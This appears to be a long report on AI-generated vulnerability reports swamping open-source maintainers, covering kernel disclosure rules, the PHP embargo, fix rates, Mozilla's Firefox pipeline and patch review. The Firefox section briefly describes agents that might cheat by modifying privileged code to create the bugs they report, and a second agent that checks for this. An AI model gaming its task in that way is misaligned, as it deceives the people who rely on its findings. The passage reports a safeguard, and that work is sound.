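Someone who finds a vulnerability in the Linux kernel emails the maintainers of the affected code and copies in a private list, which a small group of security officers reads. Willy Tarreau, who works on that list, wrote in a comment that Willison (2026) reprinted in April that it received two or three reports a week around 2024 and perhaps ten a week in 2025, and that the increase was all AI slop. Since the beginning of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, or 35 to 70 a week. Most of these were correct, and the group had to bring in more maintainers to help. The list was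 also getting duplicates every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed the duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes part of the same message, in which he complained that people spent all their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

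"Correct" here probably means only that the bug exists. According to draft guidance for senders in *Documentation*, most bugs that reach the kernel's security team are ordinary ones that senders mislabelled as security bugs because they misunderstood what the kernel is meant to protect against. curl's maintainers have the same complaint. The networking code has been affected most, according to the abstract of the Netdev conference talk *LLMs and the kernel security process*, which puts the word "security" in quotation marks when it describes the reports.

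The kernel's confidentiality makes duplicates harder to avoid. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the security team never publishes reports or the discussion of them, even after the fix is out. curl publishes every report it closes, so people can look through old reports before sending a new one. People reporting a kernel bug can check only whether the latest code still contains it, which doesn't rule out that someone else reported it yesterday.

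### Why the same bugs turn up twice

Suppose that n people search the same code and that each has the same chance p of finding a particular bug. On average they will send n × p reports of it, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The average number of reports for each bug found is therefore

n × p / [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If ten people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a given bug, each bug found is reported 1.05 times on average, so duplicates are rare. If better tools raise the chance to 50%, the average rises to 5. The ten people then find about ten times as many bugs but send fifty times as many reports.

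The two GLM-5.3 scans of Conduit suggest that the higher figure is realistic for some code. If two people had independently run one scan each and reported every valid finding, the maintainers would have received 242 accurate reports of 160 vulnerabilities, and about a third of the reports would have been duplicates. Using different models would not have prevented this, because 227 of the 265 known vulnerabilities were each found by at least two models. Conduit is fairly new, though, and the overlap may be smaller in old code, where the remaining bugs are harder to find.

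A finder who measures precision would score all 242 reports as correct, so even a perfect score doesn't measure how much work the maintainers will have. Pesoli and colleagues recommend measuring fixes per maintainer-hour, which falls when duplicates arrive.

### How rare rediscovery used to be

The finder of a vulnerability commonly gives the maintainers 90 days to release a fix before disclosing it. Lbath and colleagues point out that this embargo makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the vulnerability in the meantime. They cite a 2017 estimate by the research institute RAND that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or about 1.4%, so rediscovery would rarely make an embargo pointless.

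Tarreau's figures imply a much higher rate. If one report a day repeats another and five to ten arrive each day, 10 to 20% are duplicates. The comparison is rough because RAND's estimate concerned vulnerabilities that somebody was keeping secret, which were probably valuable and hard to find, while the kernel list receives many trivial ones. But the kernel's duplicates tend to arrive within days, and a 90-day embargo would leave time for more.

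In April 2026, Jacob Bachmeyer argued on a public mailing list about open-source security that people should treat any vulnerability found by a language model as already public, since the model would give a similar answer to anyone who asked a similar question. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) gives supporting evidence from Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux. Independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to the company while the embargoes were still running.

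### The kernel's rule

Tarreau then wrote new guidance, which arrived with version 7.1 of the kernel, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Under the guidance, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", as quoted in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation What Qualifies as Security Bug, Responsible AI*. The private list is for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, and all other bugs should be reported openly to the maintainers. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* adds that the reports have to be short, in plain text and backed by a reproducer that the sender has verified.

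The rule extends an older one in the kernel's instructions, which lets people report a bug publicly if it was trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanning tool that anyone could run again. Tarreau's guidance in effect treats language models like those scanners.

Torvalds gave two reasons for it at a conference in May. Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) quotes him as saying that bugs AI detects are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that a private list makes the duplication worse because reporters can't see each other's reports. The draft guidance adds that a small closed group is less likely to write the best fix, because it can't test as widely and may overlook some ways people use the code.

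He also argued that the reasons for quiet fixes no longer stay secret. Kernel developers used to ask operating system makers to upgrade without telling them why, and usually nobody worked out the reason. According to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Torvalds said that a blog post explaining the implications of a recent fix had appeared within three hours.

If two researchers have found a bug, a third person could probably find it too, but most attackers haven't looked for it, and a public report saves them the search. Calling such a bug "by definition not secret" therefore goes too far. Publishing does less harm to the kernel than it would to many projects, because the kernel's embargoes were always short. Once a fix exists, the kernel's team will normally delay it for no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and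 large roll-outs.

Tarreau's figures date from before the rule, so they can't show whether it has reduced the duplicates. The kernel's maintainers have also tried a less contentious remedy, deleting code so that nobody can send valid reports about it. TechSpot reports that in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital phone line, which had accounted for dozens of CVE records.

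### A test of secrecy at PHP

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates, fixed two critical vulnerabilities. The main one is a good test of both positions because several parties found it and the maintainers still kept it private.

If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could keep partly prepared internal data and later treat it as valid. On one common type of web server with default settings, an attacker could use this to run their own code without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of the bug in 2024. At the time, nobody knew of a practical attack, every possible fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one.

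The table combines the Foundation's dates with those in Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif, a security firm, starts an audit of PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme |
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaw, and OpenAI independently reports the same root cause |
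| 24 August | Wiz, another security company, reports another way to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports further ways to attack it |
| 16 October | Chainguard, which distributes ready-built software, finds the flaw after a tip |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
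| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The PHP project releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |

Three parties reported the same root cause within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year. But they were not all independent, since Calif was working under OpenAI's programme and the two may have used the same models. Chainguard's discovery is more worrying for anyone who relies on embargoes. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the flaw the same night with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt. If that is right, a rumour that a serious flaw exists can now be nearly as useful as the details.

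### The case for keeping it private

The maintainers needed the ten-week embargo because the faulty pattern could appear in many places in PHP's code, and missing one would have meant another emergency release. The project publishes only source code, and most users get PHP from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or ready-made packages, so each supplier has to build its own fixed version (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). The team also prepared fixes for versions it no longer supports and worked with companies such as Cloudflare on rules to block attacks on sites that didn't update at once. Close to 100 vendors took part.

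Under the kernel's rule, OpenAI would presumably have had to report the flaw publicly on 11 August. Attackers would then have had ten weeks to use it before anyone could install a fix. The first reported attempt to use it came on 17 October, when many companies already knew about the secret flaw.

The secret also got out because it was shared so widely. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the video, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Chainguard then released its fixed versions more than six hours before everyone else. Lorenc defended this, saying that the flaw had been easy to find, that much was already public, and that other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that they had seen only probing, and that nobody had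 told the PHP team of the decision. The Foundation complained that attackers could study Chainguard's repaired version while other users were still waiting for theirs.

On the evidence so far, Adermann has the stronger argument. The Foundation knew of no working attack in circulation at the time of the release. Amazon recorded an attempt, which isn't evidence that one succeeded. Barnes objects that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing. But the fact that no attacks came to light between August and October is weaker evidence than it seems, because a criminal who found the flaw would not have reported it.

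Volker Dusch, who worked on the PHP fixes, says anyone can now turn a patch into an attack much faster than before. But Lbath and colleagues found in public records that the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably by 2026, even though the number of published vulnerabilities had more than doubled. Most of the many vulnerabilities in their data are of little interest to attackers, so faster attacks on the few important ones might not show up in the results.

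PHP and the kernel now give people who report bugs opposite instructions. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) asks them to keep findings off social media and out of public issues, even when a reply is slow. Each policy is defensible for its project. A public report of a minor kernel bug does little harm if a fix follows in days, but a public report of a flaw that leaves most of the web exposed for ten weeks can do much more. curl's compromise, which keeps only high and critical flaws private, depends on people judging the severity correctly before they choose where to report.

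### What other projects receive

Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVE records and closed 106 other reports, which described no vulnerability, duplicated another report or didn't reproduce. Because duplicates count as failures, these figures understate the senders' accuracy. Daubois also writes that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. This supports the assumption in the worked example for curl that a false report takes as much time as a true one. The PHP team uses OpenAI's restricted security model, Daybreak Red, to group reports that reach the same fault in different ways, but a person decides every case.

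One Node.js triager, who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, described handling 20 to 40 reports a week in August 2026, in addition to those handled by colleagues. AI had written nearly all of them, and there were usually three to five duplicates. If that is the number per week, 8 to 25% of the reports were repeats, but if it is the number per bug, most of them were. The triager works through each report with an AI agent, repeatedly challenging its conclusions, and usually sends the reporter, or the reporter's AI, a long explanation of why the behaviour is not a vulnerability. After accepting too many false reports, the triager now needs much more convincing before calling one real, and pays closer attention once a person is clearly involved in the conversation.

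*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, an Axios article, covers reports made with even less human involvement. With OpenClaw, an open-source agent, almost anyone can set up a program that searches projects for bugs and submits the reports by itself. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but that some were now getting hundreds at once. He said each report created two to eight hours of unplanned work. At that rate, the Node.js triager's 20 to 40 weekly reports would take 40 to 320 hours a week, so the triager must deal with most of them much faster.

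Robinson also said that many senders can't answer maintainers' questions about the flaws they report. The kernel's instructions require senders to be available for questions and further tests, and warn that the team may abandon a report if they are not. That rule seems well suited to reports from unattended agents, but a maintainer still has to read the report and ask a question before finding out that nobody will answer.

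In October 2026, the Linux Foundation published a broader survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. It is only loosely relevant here because its findings concern proposed code changes, which arrive through a different route from vulnerability reports. Across all projects, respondents estimated that about a quarter of these changes were low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there named burnout as their main worry. These estimates would include good patches written by a model.

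In the same survey, about one contributor in five said they never disclose their use of AI. The kernel's rule applies only to bugs found with AI, and maintainers usually have to take the sender's word for how a bug was found. If people who report vulnerabilities are no more forthcoming than these contributors, a fair number could keep their reports private by not mentioning AI.

wolfSSL has had a much better experience. Its 97% confirmed share presumably describes recent or selected reports, because wolfSSL itself recalls a "slop era" that peaked around the middle of 2025, when everyone was exhausted from reviewing bogus reports. Real flaws then became more common. One release brought 8 CVE records, all of low or medium severity. By early spring 2026, the next had 15, three of them high, and the one after that had 22, including ten high and one critical. At curl, by contrast, nearly all the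 confirmed vulnerabilities have been low or medium, though the two projects may not rate severity in the same way.

wolfSSL says that it received far fewer reports than other projects during the worst month, and credits the AI scanners it had long been running on its own code. It kept to its usual average of 36 hours between a report and a fix. This is the company's own account, but the explanation makes sense. Every bug that a project finds and repairs by itself is one that ten strangers can't report separately.

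Scanning its own code helps a project less when other people have stronger models. wolfSSL was spending thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models when Anthropic ran Mythos on its code. Mythos found bugs that led to eight CVE records, and the company's earlier tests had caught none of them. Few volunteer projects could afford even those tests.

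## Which confirmed bugs get fixed

A project can confirm a bug and never fix it. Someone has to write the fix, someone else should review it, and the project has to release it. Where records exist, the share of reports that end in a fix ranges from 5% to 94%.

### Fix rates in nine sets of reports

Lbath and colleagues compiled the rates in the table from the programmes' own public records and earlier studies. Project Zero is Google's vulnerability research team, and syzbot is Google's system for fuzzing the Linux kernel. Patch the Planet is the OpenAI programme under which Calif audited PHP. Curated reports are sent a few at a time after experts check them, while bulk reports are sent in large numbers.

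| Reports | How they reach the project | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, to 2020, within 90 days | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019 to 2023, within 90 days | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
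| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm, to November 2026 | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, to June 2025 | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding that maintainers fix curated reports and ignore bulk ones, because the programmes also differ in the software they examine and in how valid, severe and old their reports are.

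The share of reports fixed could be very low only because many of the reports are recent. Suppose a programme doubles the number of reports it sends every month, and projects fix each one exactly three months after it arrives. At any moment, only the reports that are at least three months old have been fixed, which is one in eight, or 12.5%, even though all of them will eventually be fixed. Age helps Project Zero's figure, because its newest reports were already a few weeks old and its oldest about three years old when Google counted them.

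The table also includes false reports. The bounty programmes judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine, or about 640. The 130 fixes are about 20% of those, compared with 12% of all the reports XBOW sent. But false reports can't explain much of the gap between reports and fixes for the Anthropic findings that a firm had reviewed. If nine in ten were valid, as in the sample that independent firms had assessed by May, projects had still fixed only about 27% of the valid ones.

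OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, the two older fuzzing services, make a more useful comparison. Both report crashes and predate bug-finding language models, and their figures use the same 90-day window. But OSS-Fuzz projects applied to join, and their developers wrote most of the fuzz targets, while the kernel's maintainers receive syzbot's reports whether they asked for them or not. Kernel crashes may also be harder to fix, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it shows that well before language models could write bug reports, outsiders were sending maintainers more valid reports than the maintainers fixed.

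FuzzingBrain's 58% is between the two extremes and close to the 56% that the projects in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot had fixed by mid-November.

### Firefox

Mozilla is the best-documented exception to the low fix rates for bulk reports. It asked for a bulk delivery and fixed nearly all of the bugs in it. In early 2026 Anthropic set Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for unknown flaws. After twenty minutes the model found a memory error in the JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Three Anthropic researchers reproduced the error before the company reported it to Mozilla with a proposed patch. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

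A Mozilla researcher looked at a few more of Anthropic's findings and encouraged the company to send everything without validating each one, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Anthropic produced 112 reports from nearly 6,000 source files. Mozilla accepted 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity. Most of the other reports were useful too, since Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs Claude had found, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). That is about nine in ten of the reports.

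Most maintainers want people who send bug reports to check them first, but Mozilla offered to do the checking itself. This was practical because each report came with a small test case that Mozilla's engineers could run on equipment they already used for fuzzing. Mozilla's team told Anthropic that it trusted the reports because of these test cases, the detailed demonstrations and the candidate patches.

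Mozilla then began searching for itself. Its security team found dozens more vulnerabilities after Anthropic's, as Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) notes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how the search grew into a pipeline. The engineers had tried older models, such as GPT-4, as code reviewers, but there were too many false positives to use them widely. What changed this was letting the model build and run test cases. The work now goes roughly as follows:

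1. People and automated signals choose which files to search. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, an interview with the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, adds that a language model scores and ranks the files first.
2. An agent works on one file in a temporary virtual machine. Its instructions say that the file contains a bug and that it must build a test case to show it.
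3. A second agent checks the result, partly to catch the first one cheating.
4. The pipeline compares the finding with known bugs, discards duplicates and records the rest in Mozilla's bug tracker.
5. Engineers triage the bug, write a fix, review it, test it and schedule it for a release.

Cheating is a risk because some searches let the agent alter Firefox itself. Firefox displays each site in a sandbox, a process with few privileges. When Mozilla looks for ways out of the sandbox, it assumes that an attacker already controls that process, and the agent may change the code that runs there to simulate this. If the agent changed the privileged code outside the sandbox, it would be finding a bug that it had created itself.

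Mozilla started this pipeline with Opus 4.6 and then switched to Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with 20 to 30 in an ordinary month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423. The remaining 111 were split about evenly among Mythos bugs fixed in other releases, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by fuzzing and other methods. Language models therefore found at least 80% of the month's total. Grinstead gives the model about half of the credit and the system around it the other half.

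#### The labour behind 423 fixes

More than 100 people contributed code to this effort. Others built the pipeline, triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. Each fix in Mozilla's account took "one engineer writing a patch and one engineer reviewing it", Grinstead told TechCrunch in *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity*. Mozilla has not said how long this took. If writing, reviewing and testing a fix took one person-day in total, 423 fixes would occupy about 20 people full-time for a month, while curl's security team has six members.

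Fixing the bugs also displaced other work. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* warns teams that they may have to "reprioritize everything else". A company can order its staff to do that, but a volunteer project can't make its volunteers do it.

Mozilla generally rates a bug's severity without building an attack to test whether the bug can be exploited. If a sanitizer reports certain memory errors, such as the use of memory that the program has already released, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit them and rates the bug high severity. The curl team spends hours deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability, and often decides it isn't. Mozilla's rule is sensible for a browser, which constantly runs untrusted code, and it leaves engineers more time for repairs.

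An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, so the 180 high-severity bugs did not each provide a way to take over a computer. Mozilla's April post counted 271 "vulnerabilities", although by Mozilla's own definitions the 11 low-rated ones were far from causing harm.

The table has no fix rate for Mozilla because Mozilla has published how many bugs it fixed, but not how many findings its engineers rejected or left waiting. Its CVE records don't provide those numbers either, because Mozilla groups bugs found internally into shared records. Three records cover 316 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150.

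Mozilla had already made part of this work unnecessary. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with shared JavaScript objects in the privileged process. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of repairing each case separately. According to the pipeline's logs, the models tried this route many times and failed.

### Chrome, and the time a fix takes

Fix times are available for Google's Chrome, but not in Mozilla's account. From 2020 to 2023, the median time to fix an outside report was 50 days. It was 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 in 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix.

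This is good evidence that Chrome's engineers don't give AI-credited reports lower priority, but weaker evidence that AI-found bugs are easier to fix. Engineers fix the most severe bugs first, and the AI-credited ones may have been more severe. Some of the reports may also have included better test cases or come from people the Chrome team already knew.

Both browsers belong to organisations with paid engineers. A company that finds a bug in its own product doesn't have to persuade someone outside the company to fix it. Lbath and colleagues found that Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft all shipped fixes to their own code at many times their earlier rates after scanning it. Among CVE records in general, the number that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times.

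Fix times outside Chrome have hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its cases, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

The median is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only cases that ended in a fix, so a vendor that abandoned half of its reports could have the same median as before. It also falls just below the deadline every year, which suggests that the deadline largely determines how quickly vendors fix bugs. None of the sampled cases is credited to an AI system, so the median can reflect how vendors handle AI-found bugs only through the extra work those bugs create. In the latest quarter the median rose to 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure is based on 28 cases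 over six weeks.

For volunteer projects, the share of reports that get fixed is more informative than how long the fixes took, because volunteers with no spare time can keep fixing the same number of bugs at the same speed while the backlog grows.

Users also have to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which patches for desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. In another study, patches reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days when the software updated itself silently, and in 41 days when people had to update it by hand. Firefox and Chrome update themselves, so a fix to either browser reaches people sooner than a fix to a library, which usually has to pass through every product that contains a copy.

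### Why a patch needs review too

Bugs are now easy to find but repairs are scarce, and language models can do much of the repair work. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and Linux maintainers merged every fix that a research system called PortGPT adapted for older versions of the kernel. But a patch can look right and pass its tests and still leave the vulnerability in place.

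Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space that holds 100 characters, without checking the name's length. Somebody reports that a name of 5,000 characters crashes it and proposes this repair:

```c
void greet(const char *name, int length)
{
    char buffer[100];
    if (length > 100) return;   /* the proposed fix */
    memcpy(buffer, name, length);
    show(buffer, length);
}
```

The reproducer no longer crashes the program, and the project's tests still pass. But `length` can be negative. A value of −1 passes the check because it is not greater than 100, and `memcpy`, the standard function for copying memory, then treats it as an enormous positive number. Anyone who can give the program a negative length can still trigger the fault. The patch also creates a new problem by silently ignoring visitors with long names, since other parts of the program may expect the greeting to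 have appeared.

A reviewer who knows the code would ask where `length` comes from and what the callers expect. Anthropic recommends at least two automatic tests, one for whether the original bug still occurs and one for whether the program's other functions still work. The patch above passes the first if the tool only replays the original input, and the second if no existing test uses a long name. Anthropic therefore tells maintainers to examine AI-written patches as carefully as those from any other outside contributor. Experience at curl supports this advice, since one patch suggested there would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

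People write incomplete fixes too. A 2017 study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. The published figures for machine-written patches use other yardsticks:

| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from Patch the Planet that maintainers merged | 69% | Whether the merged patches removed the cause, and how long the review took |
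| Fixes that OpenAI's Defense Factory later rolled back | 0.53% | Incomplete fixes that broke nothing |
| Known vulnerabilities that models repaired in a benchmark | 80 to 84% | How the models would do on new flaws in unfamiliar code |
| Verdicts on patches where a language model agreed with a careful human reader | 85% | Which mistakes the two share |

The Defense Factory, a pipeline that OpenAI runs for selected partners, has a rollback rate of 0.53%, or about one fix in 190. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 7% in the human study because the two measure different failures. Developers usually withdraw a change because it breaks something. The patch to `greet`, for example, would stay in place until someone noticed the negative length. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product. Still, the low rollback rate does show that the patches rarely cause visible damage, which is one of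 a maintainer's main worries.

Maintainers merged 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted, but only 24% of its reports have been fixed. The simplest explanation is that most of the reports have no patch yet. If each of the 506 fixed reports came from a separate merged patch, the programme had submitted only about 730 patches for 2,118 reports. If maintainers wrote some of the fixes themselves, it had submitted even fewer. More patches would probably raise the fix rate, since maintainers accept most of them, but they would also give maintainers more to review. The programme may also have sent patches for the easier bugs so far.

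Models seem to struggle to fix harder bugs. 1Password, which makes a password manager, released a study of the problem in August 2026. Its revised title says that machine-written patches for complex, novel vulnerabilities are often "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects", which describes the `greet` patch well. Such a patch can be worse for a maintainer than no patch, because the reviewer may check the proposed lines and not the surrounding code.

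Mozilla's engineers ask a model to write a patch for each bug, but they can rarely apply it directly, so an engineer uses it as a guide for writing the real one. "We have not found it to be automatable," Grinstead told TechCrunch. Under Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy*, AI-assisted changes must meet the same standards as any others, and the person who submits them is responsible for them. Mozilla therefore still needs two engineers for each bug, one to write the patch and one to review it, although the first probably works faster with a draft.

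In Pesoli and colleagues' cost model, a machine-written patch lowers the cost of remediation but leaves most of the cost of triage, because someone still has to understand both the bug and the fix.

### FFmpeg, Google and who should pay

In November 2025 this became a public quarrel between FFmpeg's developers and Google. Google's Big Sleep had found a flaw in how FFmpeg decodes LucasArts Smush, a video format from 1990s computer games. FFmpeg's developers fixed it, then complained on X that one of the richest companies in the world was using AI to find faults in code that volunteers had written as a hobby, and was leaving the volunteers to repair them.

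They argued that the flaw did not deserve the urgency of a security report, because the format was so obscure that hardly anyone would play such a file. They also argued that Google had the money and the engineers to send a patch with the report, or to pay somebody at FFmpeg to write one, and that its disclosure rules put the volunteers under time pressure. Google normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days, and since July 2025 it had also been announcing within a week that it had reported a flaw.

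Google's defenders, among them Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, replied that finding a flaw and reporting it to the maintainers is also a contribution to open source. The format's age gives users little protection, because an attacker chooses which file to send, and a program that relies on FFmpeg may open it without anyone knowing its format. The deadline exists because vendors used to leave reported flaws unfixed for months or years. Google's early announcements are meant to prepare the companies that ship the affected code to pass on the fix. Google also supports open source in other ways, including free fuzzing through OSS-Fuzz.

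Both sides can be right about the facts. The flaw was real and somebody had to repair it, but that person had not chosen to look for it. Big Sleep's 94% fix rate doesn't settle the argument, because it would count a bug fixed by an annoyed volunteer like any other.

Volunteers are free to ignore a report, but its details then become public on the deadline. This leaves the project's users worse off than if Google had never looked, unless an attacker would have found the flaw anyway. That possibility is the strongest part of Google's case, and it is much more likely when a widely available model can find the bug.

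FFmpeg's demand for patches was reasonable, but patches would solve only part of the problem because somebody at FFmpeg would still have to review them. Funding could cover that review if someone who knows the code is willing to take the job. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the organisations that depend on an open-source project have the most direct reason to pay for its upkeep, and warn that marketing-driven interest will bring a burst of attention followed by the usual neglect.

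This splits the expense between the finder and the companies that use FFmpeg, whereas FFmpeg's complaint was aimed at the finder. Pesoli and colleagues also want the finder to pay for the checking and a first patch, which makes sense because the finder decides how many reports to send and in what condition. Companies that build products on FFmpeg benefit from the repair no matter who found the bug, so it makes more sense for them to pay for reviewing and releasing it. Google is in both groups, because Chrome contains FFmpeg code.

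Lbath and colleagues propose a similar division. They advise finders to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and advise bounty programmes and funders to spend more on review, patches and fixes for older versions than on further findings. They call this advice their own deduction, and nobody has tested it. Stenberg's experience at curl suggests that getting the companies to pay will be hard, since none bought a support contract before the July pause.

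Leaving code like the Smush decoder out of the standard version of the program is cheaper than paying someone to repair it repeatedly. People who want to watch the opening scenes of a 1995 game would then have to turn the decoder on themselves. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for removing unneeded code as moderate. They cite a company that used a language model to cut a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote-login program.

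## What the bugs are worth

A fix is worth the harm it prevents. An ordinary bug harms the users who run into it, and language models tend to report bugs that no user has run into. The harm from a vulnerability depends on what attackers would have done, which nobody can observe once the fix is out. Security researchers have argued for over twenty years about how to estimate that harm, and language models have changed several of the quantities involved.

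### A rough price for one fix

A crude estimate multiplies four numbers:

value of a fix = p × n × s × h

Here p is the chance that attackers would find and use the flaw before something else removed it, n is the number of machines where they could reach it, s is the share of those machines they would break into, and h is the average damage per break-in. A severe flaw has a high s or a high h.

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers could reach a flaw on a million machines, would break into one in ten thousand of them, and would do 1,000 dollars of damage each time. The total harm would be 100,000 dollars, so if attackers have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the fix is worth 10,000 dollars. Curl's team spent at least 30 person-hours of review per confirmed vulnerability in 2025, or 3,000 dollars at 100 dollars an hour, which is less than the fix is worth. But if installing the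 update costs users one cent per machine, the total is 10,000 dollars, which cancels the benefit. The installation cost is close to zero when software updates itself or when the fix arrives in a release that people would have installed anyway.

If the flaw appears only under a combination of options that a hundred machines use, the same calculation gives a value of one dollar. This is why Stenberg wants to reject the odd option combinations that models put together.

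Buyers of attack tools pay large sums for severe attacks on widely used products. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered five to seven million dollars for a way into iPhones and up to three million for one into Chrome, according to Pesoli and colleagues. The curl project never offered more than 10,000 dollars for a critical flaw. The gap is so wide partly because Crowdfense's clients want a secret, reliable attack that gets through every layer of protection, which may take several flaws and months of work, while a bounty buys a report with enough evidence to act on. Crowdfense would pay nothing for most of the flaws that models find, so its prices are a poor guide to what a fix is worth.

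Attackers also have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with a vulnerability, 22% with misused credentials and 16% with phishing. The security company Mandiant found that 33% of the cases it investigated began with a vulnerability. An attacker who can no longer use one flaw may buy a stolen password instead, so the formula overstates what a fix prevents.

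### Rescorla's doubt

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether all the effort that people put into finding vulnerabilities did any measurable good. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users install the fix late or never. Publication therefore causes some break-ins, whose cost Rescorla calls C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet and no attacker ever finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, which costs C_priv, and then the flaw comes out and C_pub follows as well. With p_r as the chance that an attacker finds it, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

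p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, finding and disclosing a bug reduces expected damage only if the chance that someone else would rediscover it (p_r) exceeds 50%. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage, that chance has to exceed 80%. RAND's estimate of 5.7% rediscovery a year gives a chance of only 44% even over ten years.

Rescorla did not have that estimate, so he tried to infer p_r from the rate at which people found flaws. If a program has few flaws, the rate should fall as people remove them, and any given flaw will probably be found again. If the rate never falls, the supply of flaws is effectively endless and p_r is close to zero, so each disclosure only adds break-ins.

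Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery among 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database. Of the four systems examined separately, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0 showed no clear decline. Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed one only at the very end of the data, where the figures were unreliable. On the most favourable reading of the whole set, half of the flaws are found in about two and a half years.

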